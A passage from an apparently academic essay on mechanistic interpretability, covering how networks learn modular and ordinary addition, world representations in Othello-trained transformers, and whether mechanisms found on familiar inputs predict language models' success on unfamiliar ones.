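The cosine and sine are 0 and −1 for 9, and −0.87 and 0.5 for 5. Applying the identities to these values gives 0.5 and 0.87, the cosine and sine of 60°.

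The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. The right answer scores 1, but its neighbours, 1 and 3, score 0.87, so a little noise could tip the result. The network therefore uses several circles, on which a step of 1 covers different angles, and adds up the scores. Suppose each step covers 150° on a second circle:

| Possible answer to 9 + 5 | Score on the 30° circle | Score on the 150° circle | Total |
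|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 0 or 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 5 or 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 or 10 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 7 or 9 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The margin between the right answer and the next-best answer is now 1 instead of 0.13. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed used five circles, and on one of them a step of 1 covers about 45°.

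They confirmed this account by breaking the network's scores into waves of different frequencies, one for each possible circle. Removing any of the five frequencies made the network clearly worse, while removing everything else improved it, cutting its loss by 70%. They also identified ten directions in the last hidden layer, a cosine and a sine for each circle. Without these directions, the network did worse than if it had given every answer equal probability.

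### When the mechanism formed

The researchers also measured how well the network would have done at earlier stages of training if it had used only these five frequencies. For the first 1,400 passes it memorised the training pairs. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes it built the circular mechanism, but its accuracy on unseen pairs hardly changed, apparently because the memorised answers still interfered. Accuracy jumped only in the next stage, as the memorised answers faded.

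Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training. The circular mechanism solves the task with smaller weights than memorisation does, so the penalty favours it. Their networks never grokked modular addition without weight decay or some similar pressure.

So for several thousand passes, the network contained much of a general procedure but did badly on unseen pairs. Someone who looked only at its answers would have concluded that it had just memorised the training set.

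### Limits of the modular addition result

The researchers randomly split a single table of number pairs into training pairs and unseen pairs. Each number had probably appeared in dozens of training sums, so the unseen pairs were new only in the weak sense that test examples usually are. The internal evidence that the network applies a rule is strong, but we can infer little from the experiment about inputs of a different kind. The network has no symbol for 113 or any larger number, and its steps are content-specific in Shea's terms, because its circles work only for arithmetic modulo 113.

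*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which changing the training settings led networks to solve modular addition through qualitatively different mechanisms.

### Ordinary addition in language models

Language models learn to add from ordinary text, in which sums do not wrap around. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) argue in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that these models still use a version of the circular method. They tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%.

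In these models, the activations for a number roughly follow a generalised helix. One part increases steadily with the size of the number, while the others move around circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. On the circle that repeats every 10, 36, 46 and 56 share a position, so that circle represents the last digit. According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, the model copies the helices for the two numbers to the last token, combines them into a helix for the sum, and uses that helix in later layers to produce the answer.

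To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, researchers ran the model on one sum and replaced its activations for the first number with values computed from the helix for another number. At the best layer, this raised the model's raw score for the answer to the new sum by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they copied the actual activations. Using a summary with as many dimensions as the helix but no assumed shape raised the score by 6.13. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the order of the numbers matters.

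The helix did worse than the shapeless summary on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and simple equations. The model seems to use the helix for addition and subtraction, but to represent numbers in other ways too.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models. They argue that language models use a "bag of heuristics", a collection of simple rules that each cover some problems. For 226 − 68, one neuron responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and slightly raises the scores of answers in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns, such as one of the numbers being in a certain range. Together, these neurons give 158 the highest score.

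About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the middle and late layers were enough for Llama 3 8B to calculate correctly. Nikankin and colleagues could match 91% of the most important neurons to some heuristic. But they had chosen the types of heuristic by looking at what activates the neurons. A match also required only slightly more than 60% overlap, so some neurons may follow a more regular pattern that the heuristic only approximates.

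### Do the findings conflict?

The findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Kantamneni and Tegmark mainly describe how the activations encode numbers, while Nikankin and colleagues describe the neurons that process them. A neuron that responds to the circular part of the encoding that repeats every 10 will be most active for certain last digits, and one that responds to the part that increases steadily will be most active for a range of sizes. Someone examining these neurons one by one would find heuristics, even if the neurons together carried out a rotation.

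The remaining disagreement is about whether the neurons carry out one rotation or implement separate heuristics. If they carry out one rotation, the model's errors should mostly come from imprecise angles and occur fairly evenly across sums. If they implement separate heuristics, some sums may be covered by only a few, and errors should cluster there. GPT-J gets almost a fifth of these sums wrong, which is plenty of errors to test both predictions, but both teams ran their main interventions only on problems the model had answered correctly.

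*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku, describes a mechanism that fits both the rule and the shortcut accounts. When the model adds 36 and 59, some features estimate the size of the answer while others compute its last digit. One feature is active when the numbers end in 6 and 9, and it promotes answers ending in 5. Together, the two groups give 95.

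This feature is like an entry in a lookup table, but a table of last digits needs only 100 entries and works for whole numbers of any length. Children who learn column addition also memorise the sums of single digits. So a mechanism can consist largely of memorised pieces and still be general, if the pieces cover every case and the system combines them correctly.

Lindsey and colleagues found that the model also uses the feature in text that contains no written sum. For example, the publication year in a journal citation can sometimes be calculated from the volume number and the year the journal began. This is better evidence of whether the model has something like a concept of addition than its score on sums, because the same feature contributes in contexts that look quite different.

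### A model trained on Othello moves

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. A legal move traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. To tell which moves are legal, a player has to keep track of each disc's colour, which may have changed several times.

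Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called Othello-GPT to continue lists of Othello moves. The model received only the name of the square for each move, never a board or the rules. After it trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its first choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. A version trained on a much smaller set of human championship games chose illegal moves 5.17% of the time.

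To check whether the model had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another version without any game that opened with C5. There are four possible opening moves, so this removed a quarter of the game tree. The error rate on sequences the model had never seen was still only 0.02%. Memorised sequences can't explain this, but a model that had learned many local patterns would probably also have done well, because the same boards can sometimes arise from a different opening, and the same short lines of discs certainly can.

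### Reading and editing the board

The researchers next trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the activations. Non-linear probes had an error rate of 1.7% at the best layer, compared with over 25% for probes on a network with random weights. To test whether the model used this information, the researchers adjusted the activations until the probe classified one square differently. The next layer partly undid the edit, presumably because it still had access to the earlier moves, so they repeated the edit at each later layer.

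They then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. If that board had eight legal moves, they took the model's top eight choices and counted the legal moves it missed and the illegal moves it included. They tested a thousand cases with boards that a legal game could reach and a thousand with boards that none could. The model's original predictions, scored against the edited boards, averaged 2.68 errors on reachable boards and 2.59 on unreachable ones. After the edits, the averages were 0.12 and 0.06.

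This is strong evidence that the model uses its information about the board. The probe had learned to read discs, not to choose moves, so it is hard to see how else the edits could have produced the right moves. The unreachable boards were also out-of-distribution. But they are a less demanding test than they may seem, because a mechanism that checks short lines of squares could succeed on an impossible board, where every line that matters might still be ordinary.

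### "Mine" and "yours"

Li and colleagues thought the board representation was non-linear, because linear probes for black, white and empty got at least 20% of squares wrong at every layer. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that linear probes worked when they classified squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the viewpoint of the player about to move. The model predicts moves for both players, so a black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next. If the model represents ownership along one direction, black discs will be at opposite ends of it on alternate turns, so a linear probe can't use that direction to identify black discs on every turn.

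Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, report that the new probes were more than 99% accurate from the end of the fourth layer. To check whether the model keeps a second copy of the board, they removed the directions their own probes used at layer 5 and trained another set of linear probes on what remained. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, no better than guessing.

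So the earlier probes had failed because the researchers' categories differed from the model's. A network may represent something reliably but use categories that people wouldn't think of first.

### Local rules

Some of the model's neurons follow very narrow rules. Singh and colleagues cite an example from Lin and colleagues (2024), an early-layer neuron that responds when someone has just played A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. It then marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's.

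To find such neurons automatically, Singh and colleagues trained a decision tree to predict each neuron's activity. Each tree was a flow chart of questions about the board, with at most four questions in a row. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5, the tree accounted for more than 70% of the variation in activity.

Singh and colleagues then switched off the neurons that responded to a particular line, such as a diagonal that makes H3 legal. For squares outside the centre of the board, the probability of the move fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of the positions where that line made it legal, compared with 8% of the positions where a different line did. The neurons therefore affect the moves their rules describe. But the probability did not fall that far in about two thirds of the positions where their line made the move legal, and Singh and colleagues conclude that other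 mechanisms also contribute.

These neurons could be applying the rules of Othello rather than shortcuts, because the rule for legal moves is itself local. A move is legal if at least one line leading away from the square contains the right discs. There are only 960 combinations of playable square, direction and line length, so a single layer of this model has enough neurons to give each combination its own. A complete set of such neurons, all reading the same correct board, would implement the rule exactly.

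### Testing more than the next move

Choosing one legal move is a limited test. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. With the full set of random games, every model had an error rate below 0.1% on single moves. When the models had to produce two moves, their error rates rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%. If the second move were as easy as the first, the rates would be below about 0.2%. Yuan and Søgaard still think the models learned the layout of the board, because the internal representations of different models matched closely after a simple linear mapping.

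*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposed two stricter tests of behaviour. If two sequences of moves lead to the same board, a model should accept the same continuations after both. If they lead to different boards, it should accept at least one continuation after one sequence but not after the other. A model can nearly always choose a legal next move and still fail these tests, because different boards often have many legal moves in common.

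In the main example, the models learned from turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. Almost every turn they proposed was legal, but they failed the new tests. A street map reconstructed from their outputs contained streets that do not exist, and their routes became much less reliable when the researchers forced detours. In Othello, a model trained on random games did well on the tests, while one trained on championship games did badly. The random games may have helped because they show what follows from many positions that good players avoid.

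*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), by some of the same researchers, tests whether a model applies its supposed knowledge to new tasks. They trained models further on small amounts of data for a new task that depended on the same underlying state, then examined how the models generalized to other inputs. A model trained on planetary orbits predicted the orbits well, but when it was trained further to predict forces, its predictions did not follow Newton's law of gravitation.

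The Othello models tended to treat different boards alike if they had the same legal next moves. A model trained to output the board itself sometimes got squares wrong but still produced a board with the correct legal moves. This is compatible with the accurate probes, since a model given only a few examples of a new task may not use everything its activations contain. The result suggests that the models can most easily use information about which moves are legal, and depend less on the exact board.

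### One network, two games

Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained networks on mixtures of standard Othello and a variant, with 20 million games of each. One variant had the same rules but scrambled names for the squares. The probe directions for the two notations had a similarity of 0.03, but a single rotation at each layer raised it to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions. When the researchers rotated the activations partway through a run, a network given a game in one notation made almost perfect predictions in the other.

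The structure of the board representation therefore does not depend on what the squares are called. It is less clear whether the network tracks the same board across notations, because it seems to represent two boards with the same structure in different directions, and the researchers supplied the rotation between them.

The other variants used the usual names but changed the rules. Probes trained on one game could edit the board in the other nearly as well as that game's own probes, so the network seems to share most of its representation between these games. But many sequences of moves are legal in both games and lead to different boards.

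In NoMidFlip, a variant of Othello, only the two outermost discs of a trapped line change colour. Chawla and colleagues found a small circuit in layers 4 and 5 that represents where the boards produced by the two games' rules differ and affects which rules the network applies. Of the probability the network gave to moves that were legal in only one of the games, 48% went to standard Othello moves. Steering the circuit raised this share to 68% in one direction and lowered it to 1% in the other.

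DelFlank differs more from standard Othello. It removes trapped discs from the board, starts from a different position and allows any move next to one of the player's own discs. Of 20 million random DelFlank games, about 19,500 would still be legal in standard Othello at move 5, about 19 at move 10 and at most one after move 12. Longer sequences that are legal in both games are therefore effectively out-of-distribution as examples of DelFlank, though they may appear as standard games.

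On these ambiguous sequences, the probes at layer 5 decoded the standard board with about 99% accuracy but the DelFlank board with only about 67%, although they decoded it accurately in ordinary DelFlank games. When the researchers steered layer 2 towards DelFlank, the same probes' accuracy on the DelFlank board rose from 67.1% to 77.4%. This suggests that the network had not fully computed that board, rather than that the probes had failed to detect it. The network appears to select one game early and largely drop the other.

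This is a sensible way to predict moves, because such a sequence almost certainly comes from standard Othello. But it means a network can represent a game's board well and not use that representation on every sequence to which the game's rules apply.

### Could local rules amount to a concept of the board?

Othello-GPT uses many local rules, but this does not settle whether it has a concept of the board, since people also check whether a move is legal by looking along lines. It matters more whether the rules share a representation that the model can use for other purposes.

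There is good evidence that the network uses internal representations of individual squares. Editing the representation of one disc changes the predicted moves correctly, even on boards that legal play cannot produce, and the linear representation seems to be the only one at layer 5. A state that stands for "my disc on C4" therefore contributes to checks along several lines and combines with the states of many other squares. This partly meets the Generality Constraint, but only for a small set of thoughts about discs and squares.

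A concept of the board would also have to be useful for questions other than which moves are legal. Vafa and colleagues found evidence against such a concept in the models they tested, which tended to merge boards that differed in ways irrelevant to the next move. But the original training did not reward any other way of grouping boards, so the failure may come more from how the models learned to use the representation than from the representation itself.

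A more decisive experiment would combine the transfer test with an intervention. Researchers could train the model on a few examples to judge which player has more discs, then test it on pairs of boards with the same legal moves but different majorities. In positions where a single disc decides the majority, they would also edit the model's representation of that disc's square, using the direction already identified from move prediction. If the model judged the new boards correctly and the edit reversed its answer, it would be using the same representation for two quite different tasks, which would be good evidence that it has a concept of the board. If its answers followed the legal moves instead, and the edit changed only the predicted moves, the local rules would look more like a set of mechanisms for one task.

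## Do mechanisms found on familiar inputs predict success on unfamiliar ones?

In the experiments on arithmetic and Othello, researchers looked for a mechanism and then considered how general it was. A more direct test is to find a mechanism on familiar inputs and use it to predict which unfamiliar inputs a network will get right. If the network's success depends on the mechanism, the mechanism should work normally when the network answers correctly and often be disturbed when the network answers incorrectly.

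Familiar inputs may not show what a mechanism responds to. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) imagine a model that translates English into Spanish, trained on text in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that makes the model choose the masculine "el" might represent being a doctor or being male, and no one could tell which from the training data. Only new sentences, such as one about a female doctor or a male nurse, would show which it represents.

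### Five tasks and ten changes

Huang and colleagues ran this kind of test mainly on Llama 3 8B Instruct, released in 2024. They chose five tasks for which earlier research had proposed a simple causal model. They changed the prompts for each task in two ways, keeping the method that solves the task the same.

| Task | What the model has to do | Internal variable | Changes to the prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
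| Indirect object identification | Give the name that appears only once | Whether that name came first or second | Names in Chinese; reworded question |
| PriceTag | Say whether a price lies between two bounds | Results of the two tests | Different currency symbol; typing errors |
| City attributes | Name the country a city is in | The country | Prompt in Japanese; different worked examples |
| Exam questions | Choose one of four answers | Position of the chosen answer | Options called Alfa, Bravo and so on; a misleading fifth option |
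| Harry Potter | Obey an instruction not to identify passages from the books | Whether to refuse | Longer passages; reworded request |

The researchers looked for changes that made the model noticeably less accurate. Accuracy fell by between 1 percentage point, for the longer passages, and 27 points, for the reworded question about names. They built each test set with equal numbers of prompts that the model got right and wrong, and compared several methods of predicting which ones it got right. They scored each method by AUROC, which measures how well it ranked right answers above wrong ones. Guessing scores 0.5.

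The variables differ widely in how much of the task they cover. In PriceTag, the two test results determine the answer. The exam questions come from 57 subjects, including law and algebra, and have little in common except their format, so the only variable the researchers could use was the position of the chosen answer. Even a perfect prediction from that variable would not show whether the model has a concept of a contract or a polynomial.

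### Counterfactual simulation

Huang and colleagues call their most successful method counterfactual simulation. It begins with distributed alignment search, which finds the part of the activations that holds the variable. They ran this search on 10,000 pairs of familiar prompts that the model had answered correctly.

In one familiar prompt, Anna and Ben are working at a school, and Ben decides to give a book to someone. The right answer is "Anna", the name that appears once, and the relevant part of the model's activations records that this name came first. Suppose a new prompt names two Chinese poets, Wang Wei and Du Fu, in Chinese characters. Wang Wei's name appears twice, and the model answers "Du Fu", the name that came second.

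To predict whether this answer is right, the researchers copy the position state from the new run into the run on the prompt about Anna and Ben, leaving everything else in that run unchanged. If the state records "second", the answer should change from "Anna" to "Ben". They do the same with *k* familiar prompts altogether, and count how often the swap gives the expected name:

score = (number of swaps that give the expected answer) / *k*

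This estimates how strongly the variable determines the answer when everything else varies:

*P*(*Y*|*V*) = average over *B* of *P*(*Y*|*V*, *B*)

*V* is the copied state, *Y* is the answer, and *B* is the rest of the activations, which come from a different familiar prompt each time. A high score means that the later layers process the state from the new prompt as they would an ordinary one, regardless of the other activations.

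The simplest version of the method derives the expected answer from the model's answer to the new prompt, so it can be used without knowing the correct one. It therefore detects mismatches between a state and an answer. If the model had answered "Wang Wei" while its position state encoded "second", the swaps would have produced "Ben" instead of the expected "Anna", and the score would have been low. But if the state was wrong and the model's answer matched it, the wrong answer would get a high score.

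For the name task, Huang and colleagues allow the expected position to come from either the model's answer or the prompt. Getting it from the prompt requires applying the rule that solves the task, and anyone who can do that could check the answer directly. In such cases, a good score is useful mainly as evidence about the mechanism.

### Value probing

Counterfactual simulation is slow because the model has to produce an answer for every swap. Value probing is faster and uses the same part of the activations. It trains a linear classifier on familiar prompts to tell the variable's values apart, such as "first" and "second". On a new prompt, the score is the highest probability the classifier gives to any value. If "second" gets a probability of 0.97, value probing rates a right answer as much more likely than if it gets 0.55.

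This makes sense if errors occur when the state falls between the usual values. Huang and colleagues suggest that low confidence could also reveal states outside the familiar range. That seems less reliable, because a linear classifier's confidence often rises as a state moves away from the boundary between two values, even if the state resembles nothing in the training set. Value probing also doesn't use the model's answer, so it can't detect cases where the state is clear but the answer doesn't match it.

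### How well the methods predicted right answers

Counterfactual simulation gave the best predictions in 8 of the 10 changed settings, and Huang and colleagues report that it improved the average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. Those methods included the model's confidence, meaning the probability it gave to its own words, and a probe trained to predict correctness from the activations at the last token of the prompt. Five of the settings in which counterfactual simulation came first show how much its advantage varied:

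| Changed setting | Model's accuracy before and after | Counterfactual simulation | Best confidence score | Probe on last prompt token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names in Chinese | 98%, 83% | 0.997 | 0.767 | 0.607 |
| Different currency symbol | 96%, 91% | 0.856 | 0.631 | 0.627 |
| City prompt in Japanese | 90%, 86% | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.808 |
| Exam questions with a misleading fifth option | 65%, 55% | 0.810 | 0.770 | 0.694 |
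| Reworded Harry Potter request | 97%, 92% | 0.772 | 0.739 | 0.648 |

The result with Chinese names is impressive because the classifier trained at the last token scored 0.822 on familiar prompts but did little better than chance on the new ones. But the prompts differed in more than the names. The familiar prompts ended by starting to state the answer, while the new ones ended with only "Answer:".

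An extra experiment with cities varied how much the new prompts differed from the familiar ones. Each new prompt gave two cities in one country as worked examples, then asked about a city in another country. With examples from Vietnam, the model was 89% accurate, and its confidence predicted correct answers about as well as counterfactual simulation did (scores of 0.933 and 0.932). With examples from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72% and the best score for predicting correct answers from confidence fell to 0.739, but counterfactual simulation still scored 0.931.

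A likely explanation is that the model sometimes repeated "Suriname" because it had just seen the word twice. It could do this confidently even if the state at the new city's name still encoded the right country, and the swaps would then expose the mismatch. If so, the model represented the country correctly in cases where its answer didn't depend on that representation.

### Does the causal role explain the advantage?

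Counterfactual simulation differs from an ordinary probe in both its method and the activations it reads, so the comparison above does not show which difference matters. Huang and colleagues also trained ordinary correctness probes on the activations that hold the causal variable. With Chinese names, such a probe scored 0.806, while the last-token probe scored 0.607. Probes on the causal variable's activations did better than last-token probes in all six changed settings of the name, price and city tasks.

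In the other four settings, the two probes scored almost the same because the researchers found the causal variable at the last token in the exam and Harry Potter tasks. The evidence that reading a causal state helps therefore comes from three tasks. Even in those tasks, when the question about names was reworded, a probe on activations outside the causal variable scored higher (0.749) than the probe on the variable itself (0.665).

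Counterfactual simulation often had no advantage on familiar inputs. A probe at the last token predicted right answers in PriceTag better than it did (0.955 versus 0.907), and so did confidence on exam questions (0.810 versus 0.785). Huang and colleagues found that many parts of the network carried information about correctness on familiar inputs. Only a few still did after the inputs changed, and those were largely the ones with causal effects on the answer. Someone who chose a probe by its score on familiar inputs could easily have picked one that wouldn't work on unfamiliar ones.

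But a better causal account does not always bring better predictions. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) rose with AUROC, but the relationship disappeared as IIA approached 1. The exceptions included early-layer states that the model can probably compute easily whether or not its answer is right.

The method also depends on knowing what counts as an answer. When the currency symbol was changed, a version of counterfactual simulation that extracted the "yes" or "no" from the response scored 0.856. A version that only compared the probabilities of the first words scored 0.624, slightly worse than the model's confidence. Huang and colleagues also tried the method on a 13-billion-parameter model, but only with familiar city prompts, and did not run it on a 70-billion-parameter model because of the cost.

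### Copying a state out of the new run

Counterfactual simulation predicts success on new inputs by copying the state from the new run into a familiar one. This intervention shows that the new run contains a state that the later layers would use correctly on a familiar prompt, but not that the model used the variable on the new prompt.

A clear position state could predict right answers even if the model doesn't use that state to answer. Suppose the model processes some prompts with Chinese names better than others. On those prompts, it may form a clear position state but find the right name by a different route, such as matching the repeated characters directly. The clear state and the right answer would then tend to occur together because both depend on how well the model processed the prompt.

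To rule this out, researchers would have to copy states in the opposite direction. They could take a Chinese prompt that the model answers with "Du Fu" and replace its position state with one that records "first". If the answer changed to "Wang Wei", the model would be relying on that state for the new prompt. Trying to repair errors would be even more informative. If the model wrongly answered "Wang Wei", and copying in a clear "second" state changed the answer to "Du Fu", that would be good reason to think the disturbed state had caused the mistake.

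### Hundreds of models with two possible rules

Some experimental evidence supports the possibility that a state predicts an answer without producing it. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 very small transformers to judge strings of parentheses. The training data fitted two rules. Under the counting rule, a string is acceptable if it has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from left to right, the closing parentheses never outnumber the opening ones.

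The string "(())" satisfies both the counting rule and the nesting rule, and "((()" satisfies neither. The string "())(" has two opening and two closing parentheses but closes one before opening it, so it passes the counting rule and fails the nesting rule. Li and colleagues kept all strings of this last type out of training and used a thousand of them to find out which rule each model had learned.

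All the models were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings, but they handled the new ones differently. Sixty-six accepted every new string, as the counting rule requires. Twenty-eight rejected at least 90% of them, but only three rejected them all, as the nesting rule requires. Many others fell in between.

Eighteen of the simplest models accepted a new string if its first symbol was an opening parenthesis and rejected it otherwise. They could not have been using this rule on familiar strings, because it mislabels half of the unacceptable ones. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule was left over from early training, and that the models had learned to suppress it only on familiar inputs. If so, someone who correctly identified how one of these models handled familiar strings would have predicted the wrong behaviour on new ones.

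### Attention patterns that predict the rule

Li and colleagues tried to predict each model's rule from how it processed familiar strings. They looked at the models' attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine how much information one position takes from each earlier position. In some models, a head at the end of the string distinguished positions where closing parentheses outnumbered opening ones from all other positions. The nesting rule depends on this distinction, so the researchers expected models with such a head to follow that rule.

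They were mostly right. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected more than half of the new strings. But about a third of the models that rejected more than half lacked the head, so a model can follow the nesting rule, at least roughly, without it.

The researchers then made predictions about models they had not used for fitting. Across random splits of the 270 models, the presence of such a head predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.85. The training settings alone, such as the number of layers, did better, at 0.95. But the heads predicted better than the settings when the test models had a combination of settings that was missing from the fitting set. In that test the heads scored 0.73 and the settings scored 0.54, which is hardly better than chance.

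### What happened without the patterns

To test whether the models needed these patterns, Li and colleagues ablated (disabled) every head by making it spread its attention evenly over all earlier positions. They sorted the heads into two types by their behaviour on the new strings. The first type attended to the places where the nesting rule was broken. Models with such heads rejected fewer new strings after the ablation, so the heads had apparently been helping the models follow the rule.

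Heads of the second type attended to places where the rule was not broken. They were about as good a sign as the first type that a model would follow the nesting rule, but ablation made models with these heads reject more of the new strings. In these models, the attention pattern apparently worked against the rule even though it predicted that the model would follow it. Disabling heads one at a time had weaker effects in the same directions.

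This result needs careful interpretation because heads do not always behave the same way on familiar and new strings. A quarter of the heads that looked like the second type on familiar strings switched to attending to violations on new ones. When Li and colleagues sorted heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, ablation tended to reduce rule-following for both types. So the patterns that suppressed the rule are not quite the ones the researchers would have used to predict that suppression in advance.

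Their second experiment separates prediction from causation more clearly. They studied 79 larger transformers trained to turn English statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A model could get this example right by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the one in the main clause. For "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", moving the first auxiliary produces "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?", and only moving the main-clause auxiliary gives a proper question.

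Fifty-nine models had an early head that attended strongly to the main clause's auxiliary in familiar sentences. These models were more likely to move the right verb in new sentences, and the presence of the head predicted which rule a model followed with an AUROC of 0.76. But ablating the heads changed the models' preference for the right verb by less than one percentage point on average and did not change their accuracy on familiar sentences.

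### From prediction to reliance

Li and colleagues compare their method to genetic studies that link red hair with tolerance of painkillers. A doctor could use that link to help choose a dose, but dyeing the patient's hair would not change the dose they need. Similarly, training that leads a model to the nesting rule may also tend to produce certain attention patterns as a side effect. The patterns would then indicate that the model has learned the rule without being part of how it applies the rule.

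The comparison does not apply directly to Huang and colleagues' experiment. Li and colleagues predict which of many models will follow a rule, while Huang and colleagues predict which answers a single model will get right. A pattern that is a side effect of how some models were trained may not vary from one prompt to the next. Huang and colleagues also started with states whose effects they had already shown on familiar inputs, whereas Li and colleagues chose heads based on what those heads attended to.

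Li and colleagues' other finding is a more serious problem for Huang and colleagues. Ablation lowered the parenthesis models' accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and the size of this effect correlated only weakly (0.24) with the effect on new strings. Causal evidence from familiar inputs may therefore reveal little about what a network depends on when the inputs change. Li and colleagues suggest that several mechanisms can substitute for each other on familiar inputs, and that some of these substitutes fail on new ones.

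The possibility of a backup also makes the ablation results less conclusive, because disabling a head may change nothing even if the model normally relies on that head. The heads in the question experiment might therefore be side effects, or they might be one of several ways the models find the main verb. Li and colleagues say the conflict between prediction and causation in the parenthesis models proves that such cases exist, but they do not claim that it is general.

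Within a single model, a feature can also remain equally predictive when the inputs change but have less effect on the output. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) tests a sparse autoencoder feature that detects whether a particular name is the indirect object. The paper reports that after the prompts were reworded, the feature still perfectly separated those where the name had this role from those where it did not, but removing the feature affected the model's output less than before.

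Li and colleagues think prediction is worth pursuing even when it does not reveal the cause, since an engineer who wants to know when a model will fail can use any reliable sign. That is reasonable for engineering, but a reliable sign is not enough to show that a network succeeded because it used a concept.

### Tests on newer models

*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026), the closest thing to a replication of Huang and colleagues' result on newer models, partly supports it. The paper tests whether a model's internal states predict when its verdict on a program is right. For Qwen3-Coder, a model specialised in programming, a probe on the causally identified directions transferred best when the language changed, with an AUROC 0.04 higher than the best method that ignored causal roles. For gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, no method was significantly ahead.

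The same experiments tested the learned directions in Qwen3-Coder at a layer the researchers had chosen using familiar data. After the change of language, these directions scored 0.70 to 0.75, compared with 0.48 to 0.61 for random directions and 0.668 for a probe on all the activations. But intervening on the learned directions predicted correctness no better than reading them. For this model, the advantage of causal analysis therefore seems to come from identifying which directions to read.

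The mechanism was also harder to find in gpt-oss. In two of its layers, distributed alignment search reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of only 0.54 to 0.64, although the directions it found still transferred better than random ones. No method was clearly best, which could mean that causal states are no more robust in this model, or that the researchers had not located the right ones.

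Language models that can do a sum in figures often can't do the same sum in words. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) compares the circuits a model uses for each format, where a circuit is the set of components and connections that account for the model's performance on a task. The more the two circuits overlapped, the better the model did when the format changed. Overlap accounted for which of three verbal formats were harder, which models generalised best and which individual problems they solved. It predicted success about as well as probes trained on labelled answers, without needing any labels.

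This is closer to evidence of same-tracking than a probe's score is, because it links success in a new format to reuse of the same mechanism. But the link is still a correlation. Problems that are easy for a model might lead to both similar circuits and correct answers, so researchers would also need to disrupt the shared part and see whether the model fails in both formats.

Other work shows that models can reuse little of a mechanism even within what people regard as one task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) identifies circuits separately for variants of several tasks, with 600 prompts per variant. A circuit found on one variant often failed to explain the model's behaviour on another. For some pairs of variants, the failure went in both directions, and indirect object identification had such pairs in all three models tested.

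Indirect object identification is also the task on which Huang and colleagues got their best result. The two findings can both be true if the model uses different connections for different prompts but produces the same position state. The same-tracking condition requires roughly this, a shared state that later layers use in the same way. But nobody seems to have checked whether the circuits that fail to transfer produce such a state. If they don't, the model may be solving one task with several unrelated mechanisms.

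### The AIMO Interpretability Challenge

All these experiments use fairly simple tasks or small models. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposes a competition on much harder problems, based on entries to the AI Mathematical Olympiad. Contestants receive an olympiad problem and a model that solves it, and must predict whether the model will still be right after a specified kind of change to the problem, such as renamed variables, irrelevant information or typing errors.

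The organisers had mathematicians turn each problem into a template with a program that computes the answer. In a geometry problem, the template leaves the side lengths of a triangle open, so the program can generate any number of new versions with known answers. An answer counts as fragile if the model fails on most of the changed versions, and the organisers leave out unclear cases. They planned to use 150 problems for training and 30 for a private test set, with at least eight models.

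Examples from the proposal show that strong models still have such weaknesses. Rewording one problem reduced GPT-5.2's accuracy from 100% to 60%, and adding typing errors to another reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 60% to 30%. The organisers chose these examples to show that their changes can mislead models, so the examples do not show how often this happens.

Two simple methods gave a first estimate of how hard the prediction is, on a task where guessing would be right 50% of the time. On an 8-billion-parameter model, a probe on the last token of the prompt was right 58.37% of the time, and a classifier based on the model's uncertainty while it reasoned was right 69.23% of the time. Both accuracies varied by 7 to 10 points, so the probe may have learned very little.

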